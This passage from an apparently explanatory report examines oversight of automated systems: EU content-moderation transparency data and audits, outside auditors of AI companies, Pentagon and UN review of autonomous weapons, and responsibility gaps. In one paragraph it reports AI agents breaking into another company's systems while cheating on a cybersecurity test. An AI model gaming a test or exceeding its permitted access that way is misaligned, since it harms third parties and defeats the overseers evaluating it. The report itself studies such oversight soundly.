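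The rules still depend on what companies know and choose to write. This matters more for private cars with driver assistance, whose makers may never hear about a crash, than for driverless taxis, which record nearly everything.

### Forty decisions a second

Investigators can study crashes one at a time, but content moderation involves too many decisions for that. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users the reason for removing a post, making it less visible or suspending an account, and to send a record of each decision to a public database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers all 630 million records from eight large platforms for the second half of 2025, or about 40 every second.

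heise online's *50 million times right* reports that, according to the European Commission, automated systems make half of all moderation decisions without human control. The records are less clear. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X labelled almost none that way, although it dated nearly all of them to the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their summary reports but did not label any records as fully automated.

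Many records are also late or missing. In its summary report, X counted 20.9 million actions it took on its own initiative under its terms of service, but it sent no records of them to the database. The records it did send had a median delay of 30.9 days. If a platform with that delay began wrongly suspending 1,000 accounts a day, a researcher watching the database would typically not learn of the first suspensions until about 31,000 people had lost their accounts.

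Platforms must also report how accurate their software is, and most claim it is nearly perfect. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for users' content but a *recall* of 0.15%, which would mean that the software caught only 15 of every 10,000 posts that broke the rules. Both figures can be true, because if one post in 100 breaks the rules, software that never flags anything is 99% accurate. YouTube's recall figure may reflect an odd way of counting, since it is so low and the company reported 99.96% for advertisements. Facebook reported a more believable 52%, which means that its software missed almost half of what it should have caught.

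### What a sample of 400 can establish

An auditor can avoid relying on the platform's own figures by drawing decisions at random and having people check them. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions, the auditor checks 400, and 20 of them, or 5%, turn out to be wrong. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{400}} \approx 0.021$$

or about 2 percentage points. The true error rate is probably between 3% and 7%. A few days' work by a small team has therefore produced a decent estimate for a million decisions, and the same 400 would do nearly as well for a billion.

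But if the error rate is 5%, 50,000 of the million decisions are wrong, and the auditor has found 20 of them. The platform can use the result to improve its software, which will help people in future. But the sample doesn't show which other decisions were wrong, so the remaining 49,980 people can get theirs corrected only by appealing.

A random sample can also miss a group that the software treats badly. If one post in 1,000 is in Maltese, there is a 67% chance that a sample of 400 contains no Maltese posts. To detect bad treatment of a language group, an auditor has to sample each language separately. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report accuracy by language for this reason. But of the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven.

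### Appeals

Users in the EU first appeal a platform's decision to the platform itself, which must not use software alone to decide the appeal. In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed almost 50 million of them (30%), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

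That does not mean that 30% of all moderation decisions are wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. In the example above, suppose 20% of the 50,000 people with wrong decisions appeal, along with 1% of the 950,000 people with correct ones:

| | Decisions | Appeals | Reversals, if reviewers make no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct decisions | 950,000 | 9,500 | 0 |
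| Total | 1,000,000 | 19,500 | 10,000 |

The platform reverses 51% of appealed decisions, although only 5% of all its decisions are wrong. Appeals make human review practical because reviewers handle 19,500 cases instead of a million. But 40,000 people who received wrong decisions never appeal, so reviewers never see their cases.

Someone who loses an appeal to a platform can go to a certified out-of-court body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one that covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. It accepts disputes about removed posts, suspended accounts and potentially harmful posts that a platform has left up. In the first half of 2025, such bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Their rulings do not bind the platforms, and they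 review very few disputes compared with the millions of appeals that platforms decide themselves.

How many people appeal depends partly on how hard the platform makes it. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram users could neither explain why they were appealing nor provide evidence. Reporting illegal content took between 11 and 20 clicks. In November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promises to fix this legally binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Within four months Meta must add a text box and let users attach up to three files to an appeal, and reporting illegal content must take no more than two clicks.

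Ireland's High Court has refused to halt the media regulator's investigation into whether X's complaint system complies with the law, according to The Journal's *Elon Musk and X lose High Court bid*.

### What the platform audits found

Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also pay for an independent audit every year. In the second round, at the end of 2025, auditors gave 19 platforms a negative opinion on at least one duty. Only Stripchat received a fully positive report, while Snapchat received a positive one with comments. But only 6% of the individual findings were negative, down from 11% the year before, and 79% were fully positive. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports these figures, drawing on an analysis by the accounting firm KPMG, one of the auditors.

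The most frequent failing was in promptly telling people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge it. KPMG counted a negative opinion on this duty in 43% of the audits. The finding is useful because an auditor can check the duty against actual messages, and people can't contest a decision they never hear about.

Auditors have done less well at checking platforms' broader duty to assess and reduce risks to society. John Albert (2025) found in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that first-round auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented their procedures. One firm, FTI Consulting, went further and gave X negative opinions on how it managed risk. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, partly because the Commission was already investigating it, and hired another auditor, BDO. BDO followed industry guidance and gave no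 opinion on the duties under investigation.

Changing auditors is legal, and some audit rules require it to keep auditors independent. X could also reasonably argue that the Commission might interpret the duties differently from FTI. But when auditors withhold opinions wherever a regulator has suspicions, they provide the least information about the platforms that most need checking.

An auditor can criticise a platform and still keep it as a client. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in the 2026 round FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The company again refused to introduce site-wide age checks, arguing that they would push people towards less safe sites. FTI could only repeat its finding, but the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December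 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules.

### Auditing AI companies

The United States has no comparable law for AI developers. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that reviews the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't specify what an auditor must test, as The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out.

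On 3 December, six companies, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, agreed with the administration to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work before there are agreed standards to audit against.

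Companies have already begun choosing outside evaluators, and their choices have caused disputes about independence. Anthropic picked the consultancy Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", with access like an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work. The experiment with Gujarat's pollution auditors is a good reason to prefer evaluators who are not paid by the company they assess.

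The dispute at OpenAI is mainly about access. In November OpenAI named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It will choose which staff Apollo may interview and can withhold information for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce may use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms reported here come largely from the companies' own announcements.

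OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect its models from theft, and some limits on access would be sensible even with a trusted auditor. An auditor could show those limits by publishing a list of what it asked for and did not receive.

Staff who talk to auditors also need protection. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reprinted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

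Even auditors with full access may have more records than they can read. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Three outside researchers investigated, spending six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as "significantly worse" than that of human researchers. Sampling helps when a fault is common, but a random sample of 400 would almost certainly miss a single break-in among millions of actions.

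### Too late, or never noticed

The pedestrian in San Francisco survived, so later checks could still help her as well as correct the software. The inquiry into the Tornado's loss could recommend changes to protect other crews, and governments can compensate families, but neither can undo the deaths of the two men. For weapons and missile defences, later oversight can therefore add to precautions taken before use but can't make up for weak ones. Smaller harms can also become permanent, as when a platform restores a candidate's wrongly removed post after an election, too late to affect the vote.

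Investigations and appeals also depend on someone noticing the harm. The Cruise crash was hard to overlook because it left an injured woman on a public street. A job applicant whom software wrongly rejects may receive only an email and not know that software was involved or that it made a mistake. An auditor who samples rejected applications could find the error without waiting for a complaint, but the employer will probably have filled the job by then.

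## Can institutions and states oversee what no operator can?

*Institutional oversight* is oversight by organisations that approve, restrict, review or withdraw a system, rather than by a person who watches it work. A defence ministry can't react to an incoming missile any faster than a crew can, but it has months to study a missile defence system before anyone switches it on, and it can refuse to buy the system. Similarly, an auditor may find that hiring software wrongly rejected an applicant, but a review before the employer bought the software would have helped that applicant more.

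### Nine places for control

The *comprehensive human oversight* framework sorts control over autonomous weapons by level and by time. The technical level is the weapon itself, the socio-technical level is the people who use it, and the governance level is the institutions that supervise those people. Control at each level can come before, during or after use, so there are nine places where it may exist or be missing. The framework's developers mapped the Netherlands' controls on ordinary weapons onto these nine places.

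| Level | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | UN or NATO mandate for the mission | The military's own targeting process | Report to parliament on the mission |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement, area of operations | A controller who clears aircraft to release weapons | Report on each use of a weapon, sent to public prosecutors |
| Technical | Setting for how freely a weapon may fire | Guidance that corrects a missile's course | Assessment of the damage |

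People set an autonomous weapon's goal, but nobody controls the particular actions it takes to reach that goal. No independent institution monitors the weapon while it operates, either. The targeting process doesn't provide independent monitoring because the armed forces run it themselves, and soldiers who break the rules answer to a military court only afterwards.

Nobody can control the weapon's individual actions without making it less autonomous. An independent institution can't act in two seconds either, but it could monitor the whole deployment, which usually lasts much longer than a single attack. Eleven days passed between the two fatal Patriot shootdowns of 2003, enough time for an outside body with the necessary power to tighten the firing rules for every battery. It might have left the rules alone because ballistic missiles were still arriving, but it would have made that choice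 knowing about the first accident.

The framework also separates failures of accountability that need different remedies. Better logging helps when a machine keeps no usable record of what it did, and training helps when operators lack the skill to interpret the record. Neither helps when operators could explain what happened but no institution requires them to.

Lessons can also get lost between institutions. The Dutch government reviews a mission, but the UN or NATO writes the mandate for the next one, often without the review's findings.

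The framework is better for finding missing controls than weak ones, because an armed force could have something in all nine of its places and still have poor control. The Patriot batteries, for example, had classification criteria, trained crews and, later, official inquiries.

### Green's burden of proof

Green thinks people oversee algorithms badly, and wants governments to decide whether an algorithm is acceptable before they use it, in two stages. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would have to justify it in writing. It could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or is untrustworthy, even with a person checking the output. If the agency planned to rely on human overseers, it would also have to show that they are effective and that the algorithm improves their decisions. Second, the agency would publish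 its justification, and could not use the algorithm until a democratic review had approved it.

Green's proposal would reverse the burden of proof. The rules he criticises let an agency adopt a doubtful tool by appointing someone to check it, but he would require the agency to test first whether that person notices when the tool is wrong.

The agency still writes its own justification, and it usually wants the algorithm. BAE Systems had a similar conflict of interest when it wrote the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. Publishing the justification helps because critics with no stake in the purchase can look for flaws. But publication can't supply evidence that doesn't exist yet, such as proof that an algorithm avoids very rare but disastrous mistakes. A legislature could account for this by approving a tool for one year and then voting again based on the results.

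Democratic approval is also a weak safeguard when a tool's mistakes fall on unpopular people, such as criminal defendants, because most voters will never receive a risk score. Green's first stage is meant to rule out even popular algorithms if they violate fundamental rights, but the agency makes that judgment itself, and it would be safer for a court to make it.

San Francisco offers one example of public approval in practice. California requires police forces to get an elected body's consent for their military equipment. In November 2022, the city's board of supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use remotely controlled robots carrying explosives to kill people in extreme cases. A week later, after protests, it reversed the decision. The case shows that an elected body can refuse a system and that publicity can matter more than the body's initial judgment of the policy, though people would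 have controlled these robots, so the case isn't about autonomy.

Armed forces can't publish everything in the same way, because an enemy could use a list of the situations in which a weapon fails. Most weapons reviews therefore take place inside governments.

### Lawyers and new weapons

The oldest of these reviews is a legal one. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies to any state that has joined the protocol and is studying, developing, buying or adopting a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. (The campaign group Article 36 took its name from this provision.)

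Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The reviewers can approve the weapon, with or without conditions, or reject it.

A lawyer can answer most of these questions about a rifle by examining the rifle and its ammunition. An autonomous weapon's legality depends much more on how its software responds to its surroundings, so the lawyer needs test results. Wood's anti-tank weapon, which can't tell tanks from bulldozers, may be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful beside a building site. The lawyer could approve it only for deserts, but somebody would then have to enforce that limit on its use.

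An update can also change what the software recognises as a tank. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, December 2025), a draft treaty text from the UN expert group, calls for states to review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets.

The reviews have two large limitations. States judge their own weapons and don't have to publish the results, so outsiders rarely learn what the lawyers examined or whether they ever rejected a weapon. Some important military powers are also outside the protocol. The United States never ratified it, although its own rules require legal reviews. Turkey hasn't joined either. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, it told the expert group in September 2026 that each state should conduct reviews in line with its own obligations.

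Legal review also has a narrower purpose than ensuring safety. The laws of war mainly protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded, and shooting down an ally's aircraft by mistake doesn't in itself break them. A lawyer could have approved the Patriot without asking how often it mistook friendly aircraft for missiles.

### Three officials, twice

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, this judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. The directive restricts fully autonomous weapons but has never banned them.

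An autonomous weapon that needs the full procedure goes through these steps:

1. Before formal development, three senior officials check the design, the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer.
2. Testers try the weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt to it. The weapon has to finish each attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator.
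3. Before the armed forces field the weapon, three officials review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research. They check the test results, the operators' training, the final legal review, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.
4. After fielding, the armed service monitors the weapon and retests it when its software or surroundings change.

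All three officials have to approve a weapon, so any one of them can stop it. This is a much stronger power than a veto over a single shot. But the standard they apply is less demanding than it sounds. The directive requires designers to "minimize" failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", with no figure given, while still meeting the aims of the mission.

The directive also deals sensibly with gradual change. Suppose the officials approve a weapon that recognises ten types of vehicle, and engineers add one type a month. No single update looks important, but after a year the weapon recognises 22. Although the directive leaves "substantially" to judgment, it requires a new review when a weapon differs substantially from the version the officials approved, so the right comparison is with the original ten types, not the previous month's 21.

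### What the senior review leaves out

Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected
- supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against sudden or mass attacks, and whose intended targets are equipment
- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against equipment
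- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers

Missile defences like Aegis and Patriot would normally be exempt from the senior review because they defend people against missiles. The review therefore omits some of the systems that give their operators the least time to act. The exemption is defensible because these systems have long records, a supervisor is present, and the people they protect could die if a response is delayed. But it depends on what a system is *intended* to attack, and the three airmen whom Patriots killed in 2003 were in aircraft that crews and software had mistaken for missiles. Exempt weapons still have to go through testing and legal review.

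The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a specific target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank doesn't. A drone that can attack only the formation its operator selected needs no senior review. If a software change let it search for any tank of a given model, it would need that review. Officials have to record why they consider a weapon exempt, but the directive doesn't require them to publish the record.

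In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review. The Department must still test the weapon and review its legality, but the three officials who conduct the senior review no longer check that it has done both properly.

In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, the Pentagon reportedly said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The armed forces may not have tried to build anything that required it. The review may also have had an effect by discouraging programme managers from proposing such weapons. But the statement is equally consistent with exemptions so wide that almost nothing needed approval.

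Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a policy but considered the directive an inadequate response to the dangers. Only federal employees and serving members of the armed forces can belong to the working group.

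The directive doesn't apply to mines, cyber weapons or systems that aren't weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the last exclusion is now too broad. Software now combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, and CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat that software itself as a weapon. The evidence on automation bias supports this. If analysts approve nearly everything the software recommends, it has much the same effect as an autonomous weapon, even though a person gives every order.

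### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Secretary of Defense to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. It also called for "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for adapting commercial and open-source AI.

The Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine two months earlier, adding a forecast that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. Doctrine guides commanders in planning attacks but doesn't approve weapons, so it doesn't override the directive. However, the change makes commanders likely to ask for weapons that need the senior review.

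A week after the presidential order, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) worried that a hurried update could shorten testing and lead to accidents involving friendly troops and civilians. He added that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident so that the host country would expel American forces. He asked what safeguards would prevent this and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory.

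Congress had already passed several laws that make changes to the policy harder to hide:

- Under a law for 2024, the Secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and explain it.
- Under a law for 2025, the Secretary must report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires notice of any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The Secretary may put some of this in a classified annex.

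These laws require that Congress be told about waivers, but don't give it a vote on them. Armed forces could use a weapon under a waiver for a month before the committees heard about it. Still, legislators who learn of a bad waiver can hold hearings or refuse to fund the weapon.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. In early December there was still no public sign of a revised directive, so the 2023 version remains the latest known policy. Nobody outside the government can say what a new one would change. Just Security noted in July that people in the debate can't even agree on what "autonomous weapon" means.

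The Pentagon has meanwhile moved quickly to build such weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to start work by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes plans to ask Congress for special powers to buy equipment. If Congress doesn't grant them, the Secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

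### When refusal needs the explanation

A Pentagon memorandum on anti-drone weapons, issued in autumn 2026, is one example of what faster approval might involve. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprints the announcement as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The memorandum requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk. They should generally complete legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and they may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a change creates a new risk. Any official who refuses a request must give written reasons to a central task force.

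This policy requires a written case for rejecting a system, whereas Green would require one for adopting it. An official who expects a dispute over every refusal has a reason to approve doubtful cases. The policy is easier to defend for anti-drone weapons than for most others, because hostile drones threaten bases now and people can die if approval is slow. Many anti-drone weapons aren't autonomous, and the memorandum does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety. Reusing good test data saves time at little risk. A similar rule would be much harder to justify for weapons that hunt targets over a wide area.

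Fast approval also depends on having people to do it, and the testing office has lost most of its staff, as an earlier section described. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most project teams had taken at least first steps to follow the department's principles for responsible AI. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements didn't match the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

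Ten projects are too small a sample to draw conclusions about all 300. Even if the auditors had chosen them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% across all projects. Some were also at an early stage. The staffing figures are firmer evidence. In 2023, the division that helps teams apply the principles had permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had hired three, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the other posts. The principles are in a memo that officials treat as important but that doesn't have the force of a departmental instruction.

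### What the Geneva text kept and lost

A treaty could set a minimum standard that no single government could waive for itself. The UN expert group spent three years on a possible text. Under its draft of December 2025, states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. They should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, and ensure that people can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself.

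The final report, which the group adopted by consensus in September 2026, still describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and restricts weapons that can't comply with the laws of war. Human Rights Watch lists three losses besides the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability:

- references to design and development
- references to international law beyond the laws of war
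- a reference to ethical considerations

Dropping design and development from the rules matters most for fast weapons, because a commander with two seconds per missile has to work with whatever the designers built. Rules that cover only use come too late for many of the important choices. The narrower legal scope leaves out human rights law, which governs most police work. The four deleted words are a smaller loss. They weren't in the December draft either, so negotiators must have added them in 2026 and then removed them, but that draft required that users be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects, which covers part of what predictability means.

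The group's chair also stated for the record that the definition applies to what a system can do, regardless of the purpose for which it was designed. A missile defence system with an automatic mode is therefore covered even if its crew normally approves every shot, and a government can't exclude a weapon by promising not to switch on its autonomous mode. This means the definition covers systems that many states already own and intend to keep, which is why agreement on it didn't lead to agreement on a ban.

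### Who wants binding rules

Support for negotiating a treaty has grown quickly, though the counts measure different things. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. A year later, 76 states favoured negotiations. Seventy of them belong to the conventional weapons treaty, a majority of its members. In November, the campaign Stop Killer Robots gave a higher count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument, Anews reports, but voting for a resolution commits a state to much less than joining a treaty.

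Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the November review conference to start negotiations. The ICRC wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. According to Anews, the UN's human rights office has warned that without a prohibition, weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals. A treaty wouldn't stop a gang from building a drone, but it could reduce the number of factories and arsenals that might supply one.

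The United States doesn't support a ban. It argues that automated targeting can strike military targets more accurately and with less harm to civilians. Moral arguments for a ban don't depend on accuracy. In 2023 the United States launched a voluntary declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed a year later. Turkey opposes any binding treaty and said in September that the group's work should not become a step towards one. Campaigners accuse Russia of most of the obstruction at the November talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

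The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but they give no figures or procedures for them, and governments that mean to obey the law can disagree about what it requires. A new treaty could settle those disagreements, though its opponents are right that a state that ignores existing law might ignore the treaty too.

The forum works by consensus, so a few opponents can block what the majority wants. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the experts' new two-year mandate a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

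Supporters could negotiate somewhere else, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Most of the world joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Five European members that border Russia have since withdrawn because they feared an invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would probably face the same pressure, and sooner, because armed forces expect more from these weapons than from mines.

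### Inspecting software

Even if the powers did agree, they would have trouble checking on one another. Inspectors can count missiles and measure silos, but they can't tell from the outside whether a weapon is autonomous. Two drones with the same hardware may differ only in whether their software waits for a person to confirm the target, and a technician could install the autonomous version an hour after the inspectors left.

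Reading the code would help only if the inspectors knew the weapons would use the same code in a war. Reading it would also show them how to defeat the weapons. Turkey has already said on record that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code, proprietary technology or training data, and few armed forces would disagree.

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial way around this in 2013. After each attack, the armed force would store the sensor data and the operator's commands in a sealed file. It would then release a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file. The hash doesn't reveal the file's contents, but changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. If somebody later alleged that a machine had acted without a human order, investigators could ask for the file, recalculate the hash and check whether it matched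 the one released.

Checking a file against its released hash can show that nobody altered the file after the release, but not that the file was accurate to begin with or that the operator did more than press a button. A state could also keep some attacks out of the system altogether, though satellite images and witnesses might expose a strike with no matching record. The method would work better for investigating suspicious incidents than for proving that a state has no autonomous weapons.

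A treaty can be useful even when verification is weak. The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people has no inspection system, yet no army has made such lasers a regular weapon. They had limited military value, which made them easy to give up. Autonomous weapons are more tempting, so states would have more reason to cheat and to suspect others of cheating. Rules about conduct that others can observe, such as keeping weapons that search for people out of cities, might hold up better under that suspicion than rules about software.

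### The power to refuse

Within one country, verification is easier in principle because a government can inspect its own code, but the department that reviews a weapon also wants to use it. The three American officials who review autonomous weapons work for the Secretary who has told the department to move faster. Their different jobs give them some independence, but they all rely largely on the same test reports. If the testers missed a fault, having three reviewers instead of one adds little protection.

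Secrecy makes this harder to correct. Voters can't see the reviews, and allies may not know what flies over their territory. A classified report to Congress is a check only if some members have the time and expertise to challenge it. Courts rarely examine weapons before use. The people most at risk live where the weapons will operate, and they have no vote in the country that approves them.

Even so, an institution can do things that an operator can't. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide whether to fire could not demand better identification equipment, ban the automatic mode near friendly air routes or send the system back to its manufacturer. The Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York gun after poor trials, and the Royal Air Force had the Brimstone missile modified because its original mode didn't fit the rules of engagement. Those decisions covered every later use of the weapon and didn't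 depend on anyone reacting quickly.

Both decisions came after somebody had identified a specific problem. An institution that approves everything gives no more protection than an operator who does the same, and nobody outside government knows how often officials refuse to approve autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could publish the number of weapons it has reviewed, refused, exempted and waived each year without naming any of them. This would let the public see whether officials ever refuse a weapon, while revealing very little to an enemy.

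## Who is responsible when nobody was in control?

Even a careful institution will sometimes approve a system that later kills or injures the wrong person. The officials may have read honest test reports, and the people using the system may have stayed within every limit. If none of them could have foreseen or stopped the mistake, there is a responsibility gap, in which somebody should answer for the harm but nobody can fairly be made to. There are several proposals for closing such gaps, and they work better for some kinds of responsibility than for others.

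### Matthias and the stranded executive

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term. His argument has five steps:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an event only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The operator answers for what the machine does when it works as described, and the manufacturer answers for defects. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.
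3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for those actions.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an expensive meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are a normal part of how it works. The manufacturer could not have predicted this one, and the building's staff did nothing wrong.

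The third step is the weakest. Nobody could predict that particular failure, but the manufacturer might know how often lifts like this one fail. Matthias dismisses such knowledge in a footnote because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But we often hold people responsible for taking risks. We blame a driver who runs a red light, even though the driver doesn't know whether anyone is crossing. Whoever installed the lift could similarly be held responsible for choosing one with that failure rate and no override button.

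He also admits that some accidents have never been anyone's fault, and that society shares their cost through taxes and insurance. If so, learning machines would make an old problem more common, which is a weaker claim than saying they create a new one.

### Sparrow and the surrendering soldiers

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the premise that a war is just only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths in it. He writes that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why.

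He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for fighters. It has calculated, perhaps, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

- **The programmer** is not to blame if the buyers knew about the risk. An autonomous machine can also make choices its programmer neither predicted nor encouraged, and we don't blame parents for what their grown-up children do.
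- **The commander** accepts the risk that a weapon will go astray, as an artillery officer does. But the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices.
- **The machine** cannot suffer, so nothing we did to it would count as punishment.

Robert Sparrow's "Killer Robots" concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. It compares them to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but not mature enough to bear the blame themselves.

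The law on child soldiers suggests how someone could be held responsible when nobody controls a weapon. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children and using them in combat. The court did not need to prove that he controlled each child's actions, because using the children was itself the crime. A state could likewise make it a crime to deploy a weapon that nobody can adequately predict. The commander would not be guilty of each killing, but could be tried for deploying the weapon.

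Sparrow's argument also covers less than his paper's title suggests. It applies to future machines with something like beliefs and values of their own. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day were like other long-range weapons that may go astray. People chose the fixed criteria in the Patriot crews' software, so his argument does not excuse those people.

### Four gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias and Sparrow focus too much on blame. It distinguishes four kinds of responsibility, each of which can be missing on its own.

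| Kind of responsibility | What it requires | How AI can leave a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone deserves blame because of what they intended, knew or controlled | A driverless car causes an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted |
| Moral accountability | People can explain their reasons to one another | A doctor can't tell a patient why the software made its diagnosis |
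| Public accountability | Officials explain their conduct to a public body that can judge it | A contractor won't disclose how its software decides who receives benefits |
| Active responsibility | People know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do it | An engineer thinks only about the product's technical benefits |

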